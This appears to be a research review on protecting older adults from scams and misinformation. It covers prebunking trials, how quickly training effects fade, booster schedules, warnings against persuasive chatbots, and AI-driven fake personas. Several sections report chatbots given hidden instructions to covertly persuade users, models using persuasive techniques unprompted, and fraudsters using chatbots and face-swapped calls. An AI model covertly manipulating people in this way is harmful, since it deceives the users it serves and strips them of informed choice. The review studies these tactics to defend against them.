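People who helped a victim had the highest average, though it was not significantly higher than that of people who chatted with a scammer. They may have done well because they saw more of the tactics. All three planned tactics came up in 90% of conversations with a victim, but in only 35% of those with a scammer, mostly because people showed no interest or left early. One participant said of scammers, "I don't even want to look at it." Refusing to engage is an excellent response to a real scammer, but in the study it gave people less practice.

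### Designing for older learners

None of these trials compared a slow version of a course with a fast one, or a course taught in a library with one on a website. Most advice on designing training for older people therefore rests on indirect evidence and course designers' own observations.

When Deng and colleagues tried out their materials, older people grew visibly tired after 30 minutes and found the text on phones too small, so the researchers enlarged the text and limited each topic to six tactics. *MediaWise for Seniors* moves more slowly than most courses, and people can stop and return to it later. A shorter lesson covers less, but people who are too tired to follow the second half of a longer one won't benefit from that half anyway.

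Repetition probably helps, since the full set of letters to mail-fraud victims had a clearer effect than a single letter. But the Georgia State results suggest that older people are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen before, so a course that keeps quoting a scammer's promises could make them more believable. Repeating the name of the tactic and what to do about it would be safer.

Familiar places and presenters may make people more willing to take part. Deng and colleagues held their sessions at a community centre that participants already used, and *MediaWise* hired well-known television journalists as presenters. Familiar content may also help. In the UCLA experiment, people judged emails more accurately when the emails were relevant to their own lives. Australian libraries have piloted a media literacy course, and 97% of participants would recommend it to a friend (Stuff,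 2026). Almost all library staff in Australia consider media literacy work essential, but only 10% feel properly equipped to do it.

However, enjoyment is a poor guide to learning. In one American experiment in the Barnett review, people aged 50 to 65 trusted a comic strip about misinformation more than a written text, but the comic strip did not significantly improve detection. In China, the people who only read a conversation were the most willing to use the training again, although this difference could have been due to chance. They scored lowest of the three trained groups, and significantly lower than the people who had helped a victim. A library that chose a course by satisfaction survey could easily pick a less effective one.

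Feedback has somewhat better support. In the *Bad News* experiment that included five participants over 50, players who received feedback afterwards became better at telling real news from misinformation than players who didn't. Nearly all the players were younger, but there is no obvious reason older people would need feedback less.

Having company during inoculation is the least studied of these choices and may be among the more useful. In China, a researcher sat with each participant, but only to help with the technology and stop the chatbot if it went wrong. In Slovenia, people over 65 played a fact-checking game and were keen to debate what counts as fake news. Helping someone else may also protect the helper. Deng and colleagues cite a field experiment for AARP in which people who had advised others against fraudulent telemarketing became less likely to fall for it themselves.

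The helper role confused or disappointed some participants, though. One suspected that the simulated victim was a scammer and refused to get involved. Another reported feeling let down when a victim would not listen. A person running the session can explain the exercise, or point out that real victims are also hard to persuade, better than a website would.

### Who is missing

The oldest people are nearly absent from this research. Only five of the 144 participants in China were over 80, and the oldest person in the UCLA experiment was 81. More than half of the Chinese participants were in their fifties, which puts many of them closer in age to the middle-aged people in other trials than to the 85-year-olds who received the staged calls in Chicago. Barnett and colleagues say that researchers understand little about people over 70 and should stop treating everyone over 50 as one group.

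This gap matters because judgement may change late in life, and an average for everyone over 50 would hide the change. In a University of Florida study reported by HealthDay, people over 70 were worse at spotting fake news, probably because they looked at it less closely. The researchers think knowledge and experience make up for slower thinking until very late old age.

None of the three trials described in detail here was designed for people with cognitive impairment. Alberts and colleagues acknowledge that their older participants, who had joined a website for paid research, were probably functioning well for their age. Someone with dementia might score well a few minutes after a lesson and remember none of it the following week. A trial would have to retest participants after a delay to detect this, and might do better to train a relative alongside them.

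People who rarely go online are also missing from these trials, because the UCLA experiment and the *MediaWise* course took place on the internet, and Deng and colleagues accepted only people who used digital devices in daily life. Barnett and colleagues cite an Age UK estimate that about 2.4 million people over 65 use the internet less than once a month. Criminals can still reach them by phone and post.

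Programmes for older adults usually teach basic skills first. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* includes one in Singapore that worked with 138 people aged 55 and over in their homes, typically for three months. Their digital literacy improved. Going online also exposes people to new kinds of fraud, so such a programme would be a good place to teach them how to check a message or a caller, and to test whether they do.

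## How long the effects last

Most training effects shrink within weeks. People usually keep some protection for about a month, and a reminder can restore part of what they lose. Very few trials have followed anyone for longer than six months. The most detailed evidence on why the effects fade, from experiments with misinformation, suggests that people forget what they learned.

### A month after a text, a game or a video

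*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans. In the text experiment, people read an article that prepared them for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the causes of global warming. They saw the petition the same day, or about 8 or 29 days later, and then estimated how many climate scientists think humans are responsible. In the game experiment, people played *Bad News* and rated the reliability of social media posts. In the three video experiments, people watched the emotional-language video, mostly in a 30-second version that worked as well as the full one, and tried to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

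Some participants also got a booster after eight or nine days. Readers got the same article again, and players got a new five-minute chapter of *Bad News* in which they practised three techniques of their choice. Viewers saw either the original video, a "threat" video, or a "memory" video. The "threat" video used emotional music and warned them about manipulation but explained nothing. The "memory" video repeated the explanation without the music or the warning.

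The table shows how much better trained people did than untrained people, in standard deviations. The video results come from the last of the three video experiments.

| Training | Same day | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

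The text lost nearly half of its effect in the first eight days, but only another seventh of the original effect over the next three weeks. Memory for other material also fades quickly at first and then more slowly. McGuire had expected protection against new arguments to grow for some days after the training, but Maertens and colleagues found no sign of that.

The conclusion that the effects of games fade faster than those of texts is based on thin evidence. The game experiment ended with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. After nine days, the plausible range for the game's effect was zero to 0.50, which includes the text's effect of 0.38. The test was also easier for people who read the text. It told them that scientists agree, so they could do well a month later just by remembering this, while *Bad News* players had to recognise six techniques in unfamiliar posts.

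Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that videos can work for a month, but in their discussion they say that the effect was no longer significant within two weeks unless people got a booster. The two statements probably differ because everyone in the last experiment took a test on the day they watched the video. The researchers count that test as a booster because it made people practise what they had just learned.

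### Forgetting or lost motivation

Maertens and colleagues tested whether protection fades because people lose motivation, as McGuire proposed, or because they forget the lesson. They measured memory with 12 questions about the content, such as which example the video used, and motivation by asking people how far they agreed with statements about wanting to resist misinformation.

People who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better, whatever the format, and memory generally predicted resistance better than motivation did. Boosters improved memory: people who read the article twice scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on the memory test than people who read it once, and the second game raised scores by 0.54. Neither booster had a detectable effect on motivation. A month after the text experiment began, people who had read the article twice, once or never were about equally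 motivated. In the video experiment, the memory video left people with a larger advantage (0.44) than the threat video did (0.26). Motivation still seems to help indirectly, since motivated people remembered more.

The comparison between the two videos is weaker than it looks because the threat video did not measurably increase people's motivation. The experiment therefore can't show what effect an increase would have had. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted that the threat video could ever have worked as a booster, because it gave people nothing to think about.

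Better memory did not always improve resistance. The second game improved players' memory but did not significantly affect their ratings a month later. Watching the original video twice improved memory slightly more than the memory video did (0.33 against 0.27), but those viewers' final advantage was only 0.25, about the same as that of people who got no booster. Chance may explain some of this. Forgetting is still the better-supported explanation, but people can also remember a lesson and fail to use it.

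### Investment fraud after six months

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, followed people for longer and tested them on scams. They recruited nearly 2,000 adults, with an average age of 54, from a representative US panel that gives a tablet and an internet connection to members who have neither. One group watched a three-minute video about five tactics in investment fraud: promises of huge returns, false expertise, claims that everyone else is investing, artificial scarcity, and small favours that make people feel obliged. Another group read the same information, and a control group received no training. Three months later, half of the trained participants repeated the lesson in the other format.

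All participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in several schemes. The fraudulent pitches came from real cases, and one promised returns of between 2% and 3.4% a day. The honest pitches described ordinary funds from a large brokerage.

Right after the lesson, average willingness to invest in the frauds was 3.0 among readers and 3.2 among viewers, compared with 5.4 in the control group. Interest in the honest fund fell much less, from 5.1 to 4.5 among readers and 4.8 among viewers. Six months later, people who had received only one lesson were no different from the control group. Among those who had also received the reminder, willingness to invest in the frauds averaged 5.2, compared with 5.8 in the control group, and they were no less willing to invest in honest funds. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the difference on the frauds was 0.55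 points, about a quarter of the immediate effect.

The reminder preserved a little discernment. People who had received it estimated the chance of losing most or all of their money in a fraudulent scheme at 14.5% on average, compared with 11.3% in the control group. Trained people had estimated it at about 33% right after the first lesson. Even after a reminder, people found the frauds more attractive than the honest funds.

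Burke and colleagues take this as evidence for repeated lessons. But at the final test, people who got a reminder had last seen the material three months earlier, and the others six months earlier, so the difference may come from how recent the last lesson was rather than how many lessons people had. The study can't separate these explanations because it tested nobody three months after a single lesson.

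For people who have already lost money to fraud, the evidence covers a much shorter period. Burke and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Scheibe and others, who telephoned past victims to warn them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, the victims were more resistant to a telemarketing pitch, especially if it used the scam they had been warned about.

### Five months on Instagram

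The Instagram test in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* seems to contradict all this, because the effect was just as large five months later. Soon after the campaign, 60% of people who had watched the video identified the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of the control group. After five months, the figures were 66% and 44%.

But this was a quasi-experiment, because Instagram's advertising system doesn't let researchers assign people to groups at random. The researchers used birth months instead. Users born in April, July or October formed the control group and did not see the video. Birth month is a reasonable substitute for random assignment, but the treated group included only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those who saw the advertisement. These people were probably more interested in manipulation than most, and the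 control group was not selected this way.

The gap may have stayed the same because it reflected a difference in interest, which would not fade in five months as a memory does. The researchers suggest that it lasted because a single simple technique is easy to remember, but they acknowledge that more motivated people may have answered the second quiz. They could not follow individuals, so they showed the quiz to the same two audiences again. Only 244 treated users and 432 controls answered, and most had probably not answered the first time. The result is therefore weak evidence that a 19-second video protects anyone for five months.

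### Dropout and repeated tests

The table compares the trials by how much of the immediate effect remained at the last test.

| Training | Time since last lesson | Effect remaining | Dropout | Also tested straight after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 29 days | 38% | 48% | No |
| *Bad News* | 29 days | None detectable | 47% | No |
| Emotional-language video | 29 days | 78% | 60% | Yes |
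| Investment lesson | 6 months | None detectable | 10% | Yes |
| Investment lesson and reminder | 3 months | About 25% | 10% | Yes |
| Instagram video | 5 months | All | Unknown | Probably not |

In the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, trained and untrained people dropped out at similar rates, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But people who return for a third survey are likely to be more conscientious than those who don't, and may remember more, so the results probably overstate how well the general public would retain a lesson. The investment trial lost far fewer people, so its finding that a single lesson had no effect after six months is the most reliable in the table.

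Repeated testing can distort results in either direction. A test gives trained people extra practice, which slows their forgetting. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues found this in earlier experiments, reported in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, in which groups of 151 to 194 people played either *Bad News* or Tetris. The effect of *Bad News* faded within two months, but repeated tests helped preserve it. A test can also teach untrained people something, which makes the training look less effective. The trials of *ShieldUp!* (21 days) and Ofcom's dating game (four weeks) may have had one or both of these problems. Outside a trial, people aren't usually tested on the day of the lesson, so the 78% for the video is probably too optimistic as a forecast.

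### What forgetting means for older learners

If protection depends on memory, it may fade faster in older people. Ageing tends to weaken recollection, the ability to remember where information came from and whether it was true. It has much less effect on familiarity, the sense of having come across something before. An older person might therefore find the phrase "safe account" familiar but forget that they heard it in a warning.

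In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) studied a related question, how long corrections last, in 109 Australians aged 50 to 87 who had been screened for cognitive impairment. Participants rated 20 myths and 20 facts, including the myth that listening to Mozart raises a child's IQ. After each one, they learned whether it was true, either in a brief statement or with a few sentences of explanation. Separate groups then rated the claims again immediately, half an hour later, a week later or three weeks later.

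Belief in the myths fell sharply and then gradually rose again, though not to its original level. People aged 65 and over kept their corrected beliefs less well than those aged 50 to 64. After one to three weeks, a detailed explanation worked better than a brief one for the younger group but not for the older one.

This experiment tested debunking, so it is only indirect evidence about prebunking. Participants had to remember the verdict on 40 particular claims, whereas someone trained against scams has to recognise a tactic in a message they have never seen, which may depend less on remembering details. The evidence that older adults forget faster is also weak. The older group did worse on average across all four intervals, but the gap between the groups did not reliably widen with time, and only 54 people took the test after one or three weeks.

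Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, found a similar weakness after one to three days. Older adults noticed corrections as often as younger adults did but remembered them less well, although their beliefs were about equally accurate. People who remembered a false headline were more likely to remember the true one. This link was as strong in older adults as in younger ones when they chose from a list of answers, but weaker when they had to recall the answer from a cue. A card beside the phone listing common scam stories might therefore help older people more than a lesson they have to recall unaided, though none of these experiments tested such a card.

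Other results are more encouraging. Half of the people who completed the last video experiment were 55 or older, and participants overall kept most of the effect for a month. The older people in China who practised on a simulated scammer also kept their scores for a month, although many did not return for the follow-up test. Healthy people in their fifties and sixties can evidently retain a short lesson for several weeks. There is almost no evidence either way for people over 80.

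### What a booster programme would demand

These results suggest that a programme should send its first reminder after roughly ten days, because people forget fastest in the first days. After that, it should send one at least every three months, the longest gap after which Burke and colleagues found any effect. A participant would get the original lesson and four reminders in the first year, then four reminders in each later year. At three minutes each, these would take at most about 15 minutes a year.

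The organiser of a programme for 100,000 people would have to deliver 500,000 lessons and reminders in its first year. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports that an Instagram campaign cost about $7,300, or 16 cents for each person who watched at least half of the video. At that price, 500,000 such viewings would cost about $80,000. Reaching the same people again is also feasible, since the follow-up quiz reached 39,354 of the 45,285 people in the treated audience. But those users were under 35, and the video was much shorter than the investment lesson. Many people in their eighties would need a letter or a phone call. If a letter cost a dollar to print and post, sending all the lessons and reminders that way would cost $500,000 in the first year.

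Participants would also have to stay in the programme. In the investment trial, 92% of the people due to get a reminder received it. If a programme with 100,000 participants kept 92% of them at each reminder, about 72,000 would remain after four reminders. But the trial's participants belonged to an established research panel. In the text experiment, about a quarter of participants had dropped out after ten days. If the programme lost a quarter at each reminder, only about 32,000 would remain after four.

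Reminders should probably repeat the explanation and include a short quiz, since a warning alone did little in the video experiment. The added benefit of several reminders is unknown. In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to calling a month "long-term". Maertens and colleagues replied by predicting that more than five boosters would make the effects last for many months, but nobody in their experiments received more than one.

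Even a well-run schedule would leave participants weakly protected for long periods. By the end of each three-month gap, they might have only a quarter of the protection they had straight after a lesson. In the investment trial, the reminder helped participants on average but had no detectable effect on the third with the lowest cognitive test scores. Six months later, those who had only read the text were less worried about losing money in the fraudulent schemes than similar people who had received no lesson.

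## Warnings tested against persuasive chatbots

Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can weaken its influence in the conversation that follows. In two American experiments, a short warning reduced the change in people's political attitudes by an estimated 48%. Neither experiment tested whether the protection lasts. A related experiment suggests that people who distrust a chatbot also resist it when it is right.

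### How persuasive chatbots are

AI can now out-persuade skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader without knowing which, and rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

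The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

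| Human persuaders | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

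The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. An average conversation with the AI contained about 37 factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants whose partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel that the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This is a problem for any training that relies on spotting falsehoods, because people can't realistically check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

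The AI's effect mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later. In the donation experiment, the researchers found no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. But it matters less in fraud if the victim later changes their mind, because a fraudster needs only one payment.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Those participants had agreed to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who first used it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (regular payments to everyone, without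 conditions) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. More than a fifth of those who answered the final survey were 65 or over.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.069), while one overt conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert argument would swing the vote by about 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by about 21.

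One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added features midway to draw people towards economic topics. The arguments were also shorter, with about 54 words on the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Even among people who received the covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068.

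Chatbots with no hidden instructions also use persuasive techniques. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) simulated 6,000 everyday conversations and found that AI models used them unasked, mainly logical appeals and framing. But these techniques don't necessarily change people's minds. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that discussing a policy with a model moved voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but they detected no effect when the same models conversed naturally, without steering.

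Secretly changing people's politics through an everyday assistant therefore looks difficult. This is less reassuring about selling and fraud, because someone who asks an assistant which hearing aid to buy has already raised the subject, and a criminal can set up a chatbot only to persuade. An earlier test by Velez and colleagues suggests that covert persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject. They paid participants to talk to a chatbot about social media, and secretly told it to defend social media's effect on mental health in some conversations and to be balanced in others. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

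Users might protect themselves by noticing the persuasion and leaving. In the main experiment, people in the covert group were more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. Both differences were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, so most people probably did not notice the persuasion.

### A notice before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told participants that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can "prompt" a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, and that a chatbot may present only one side of an issue. A control group saw no warning.

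In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty, with Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue.

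The table shows how much less people's attitudes moved after a notice, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Notice | Reduction in attitude change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general notice | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Second experiment, general notice | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Second experiment, notice naming the AI's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |
| Both experiments combined | 2.06 | 0.73 to 3.40 |

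Warnings that named the side the AI was arguing for had no detectable advantage over general warnings, although the uncertainty intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit. If general warnings work about as well, that is useful, because outsiders rarely know what instructions a chatbot has received.

Orchinik and Rand's main result is that the notices reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The reduction is smaller in the raw figures. Attitudes in the control group moved by an average of 8.42 points, and the notices cut this by 2.06 points, or about a quarter. The two results differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic before averaging, and the control group's attitudes moved much more on some topics than on others.

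Some of the 8.42-point shift was probably not persuasion. People who happen to give an unusually extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. Because the AI argued against people's first answers, this movement would look like persuasion in both groups and make the notice's percentage effect look smaller than it was. The notice may therefore have cut persuasion by about half, but the size of the cut is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

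Warned people's trust in AI fell only 0.83 points more on a 100-point scale than the control group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the notice protected people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to change people's minds, so a notice that made people resist all chatbots, including honest ones, could have produced the same result.

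Participants read the notice just before the conversation and gave their final answers straight afterwards, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts. The experiments covered only political questions, most of which have reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand report no results by age. A notice on the screen could suit older people because they would not have to remember it. But fraudsters will not put one on their own chatbots, so potential victims would have to remember a warning from somewhere else, and the effects of most training fade within weeks.

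### Labels, disclaimers and discredited sources

Other notices about AI have had less effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policy moved readers' views by nearly 10 percentage points. Labels identifying the author as an AI or a human made no significant difference, although about 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

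*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested stronger measures on 603 and 620 American adults, whose average age was 45. Participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about it, for example that these tax cuts would help all of society.

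In the first experiment, some people began with a passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make false claims. Others saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Neither measure significantly reduced the article's influence, although the passage did reduce people's trust in AI. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, AI's arguments affected people less even though they trusted AI about as much as before. General trust in AI is evidently a poor measure of whether a warning has worked.

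The second experiment used a longer passage, which also described how AI can invent experts and statistics, and an article that contained invented experts and statistics. Another group read a short correction after the article, saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The passage reduced it by 0.25, but this could have been chance (p = 0.071). The difference between the two was not significant, so these results don't establish that debunking works better than discrediting AI in advance. Only people who read both the passage and the correction showed no detectable influence from the article.

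A later experiment suggests that discrediting AI has a small effect that Spearing and colleagues may have been unable to detect. In *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-written one about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Explaining how AI can mislead reduced the misleading article's influence, and adding an educational activity reduced it further, but neither eliminated it.

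Debunking is also hard in private conversations, because fact-checkers can't correct claims they never see. A relative or bank might find out what a chatbot told someone only after the person has lost money.

Orchinik and Rand's notice may have worked better than the label and the disclaimer because it concerned motives. Readers who know that the AI may be trying to persuade them can allow for one-sidedness without finding any error, while those who know only that AI makes mistakes may accept a well-written argument if they find none. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in topic and format, and Spearing and colleagues' participants read an article instead of talking to a chatbot. Even if it is correct, knowing who is paying for a sales pitch may not help shoppers resist it.

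### When the chatbot is right

Chatbots also give people accurate information, and a warning could make people reject it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes a study in which 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. ChatGPT, instructed not to make up evidence, tried to change their minds over three exchanges.

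Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. Some of them read a stronger version, which also described its chief executive's links to that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, after the stronger warning. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning.

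People who saw the stronger warning also wrote and argued more. Inoculation is supposed to make people argue back, but here they were resisting information that most experts consider correct.

DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a different notice, which said that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. This notice was much milder than Orchinik and Rand's warning about manipulation, and it had no detectable effect. Mild wording may not discourage people from following good advice, but it may also give little protection against bad advice. To test this, researchers would have to try the same notice with both honest and manipulative chatbots and measure whether people get better at telling them apart.

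Too much distrust could seriously harm older people. For example, a caller might tell an older person to move their savings to a "safe account", and the person might ask a chatbot whether the call is genuine. If the chatbot correctly identifies a scam, but an earlier warning has led the person to discount chatbots' answers, they could ignore it and lose their savings.

### From forewarning to inoculation

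Orchinik and Rand's notice is only a forewarning, because it neither shows nor refutes a misleading argument. It may make people wary, but it leaves them to find their own counterarguments. Most adults can think of some when the subject is the death penalty, but they may have none when it is an unfamiliar investment or medical device. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their passage may have had so little effect partly because readers distrusted the article but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with it.

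Technique-based inoculation is more promising than refuting particular claims, which would not help much against a chatbot that can produce dozens of new ones in a few minutes. A lesson could show a short exchange in which a chatbot piles up claims, explain that making many claims doesn't make a case strong, and have people practise pausing to check the most important one. None of the experiments described here tested such a lesson.

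The nearest equivalent is a 15-minute tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Participants play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that would earn the highest reward. They also compose persuasive messages and see how a chatbot can use emotion and personal details to influence someone. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

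The 274 participants, aged from 18 to over 65, then each chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a charity donation, another tried to get money by any means, and the third was a hotel-booking assistant that promoted certain hotels as "Featured". Across all three, the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% interval 1% to 66%). If 50% of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be.

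Trained people were less likely to be persuaded by each of the three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build general resistance. They also see a hint of discernment, because among those who paid, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and participants knew the money was imaginary. The researchers also did not test them again later.

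## Synthetic personas: fake accounts, cloned voices and chat partners

AI has removed many of the signs that once exposed a fake person, such as clumsy writing or a robotic voice, but criminals still have to ask for money and keep the victim from checking. Most people, young or old, can't reliably tell a generated face or a cloned voice from a real one, so a fixed routine for checking who someone is protects them better than training to spot fakes by sight or sound.

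### Which warning signs remain

Scam training teaches people to spot both flaws in the forgery and the steps a criminal has to take to get paid. AI does much more to hide the flaws than the steps.

| Warning sign | What AI changes | Does the fraud still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad spelling and grammar | Corrects it, in many languages | No |
| Odd email or web address | Very little | Usually, because the criminal doesn't control the real one |
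| Strange images, robotic voice | Removes most of the flaws | No |
| Urgency | Very little | In quick frauds, to leave no time for checking |
| Secrecy | Very little | Often, because a relative or a bank might object |
| Request for money or information | Can delay it by weeks of friendly chat | Always |
| Refusal to be verified | Can fake a video call | Yes, if the victim chooses the check |

Criminals already use AI in these ways. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Scammers also routinely made short "verification" video calls with a swapped face. Someone who has learned to ask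 an online friend for a video call may now come away more convinced that a fake friend is real.

An odd address is still a useful sign of fraud in an email, but a stranger on a messaging app may have only a name and a picture. Urgency alone is weak evidence of a scam, but a caller who wants money immediately and asks the listener to tell nobody is much more suspicious. Technique-based inoculation should also work against AI personas, because false urgency is the same tactic in a cloned voice as in a badly written email. Few trials have tested this.

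### Learning to spot fake accounts

The closest direct test of training against false identities used political accounts. Lees, Banas and colleagues (2023), in *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy*, studied a free online quiz that shows people eight social media profiles and asks whether each is real. Some belong to real people, and the others are "trolls", fake Americans invented by Russia's Internet Research Agency to influence US politics. After each answer, the quiz points out features that suggested the account was real or fake, such as extreme content, a lack of personal details or an attractive young face.

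The researchers randomly assigned 2,847 Americans to take the quiz or play the video game *Snake*. They had recruited 937 of them separately because they were aged 60 or over. Everyone then judged eight new accounts, four real and four from Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan influence operations. Answers of "not sure" counted as wrong. The values of d′ and c in the table come from applying the standard formulas to the group averages.

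| | Took the quiz | Played *Snake* |
|---|---|---|
| Trolls called trolls | 66% | 49% |
| Real accounts called trolls | 49% | 38% |
| Real accounts called real | 40% | 46% |
| d′ (discernment) | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| c (response bias) | −0.18 | 0.17 |

The quiz raised the average score from 3.82 to 4.25 out of 8. People got slightly better at telling trolls from real accounts, but the larger change was in their response bias, which shifted from "real" to "troll". Even after the quiz, they called nearly half of the real accounts trolls. That may do little harm when the account belongs to a stranger with political opinions, but it would do more if people were as suspicious of messages from a new neighbour or a distant cousin.

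Older participants classified the accounts less accurately than younger ones, whether or not they regularly used Twitter. But Lees and colleagues found no sign that the quiz helped older participants less. This is more encouraging than the *Bad News* result, in which older players improved less, and it is fairly good evidence because the study included many older participants. The quiz also made people less confident that they could spot fake accounts, which is useful if it leads them to check.

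The quiz did not cover news headlines, but people who had taken it rated fake headlines as slightly less reliable (3.24 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale), while their ratings of real headlines hardly changed (4.92 against 4.95). This looks like a small amount of transfer rather than general distrust, although the test had only four fake headlines and two real ones.

The fake accounts in the test dated from 2017, before chatbots could run a convincing profile. An AI persona can now have an ordinary middle-aged face and years of plausible detail about a garden or a bad knee, so two of the signs in the quiz would mislead people. An influence operation still has to push its message at some point, which makes extreme or one-sided content a more durable sign. The researchers did not retest participants, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

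### Generated faces

Older adults seem to be worse than younger ones at recognising AI-generated faces. In *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 61 people aged 18 to 37 and 86 people aged 60 to 89 rated photographs of real faces and AI-generated faces from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real). Both groups rated the generated faces as more realistic than the real ones, but the difference was much larger among older people. Real faces averaged about 0.2 in both groups, while generated faces averaged 0.43 among younger people and 1.28 among older people.

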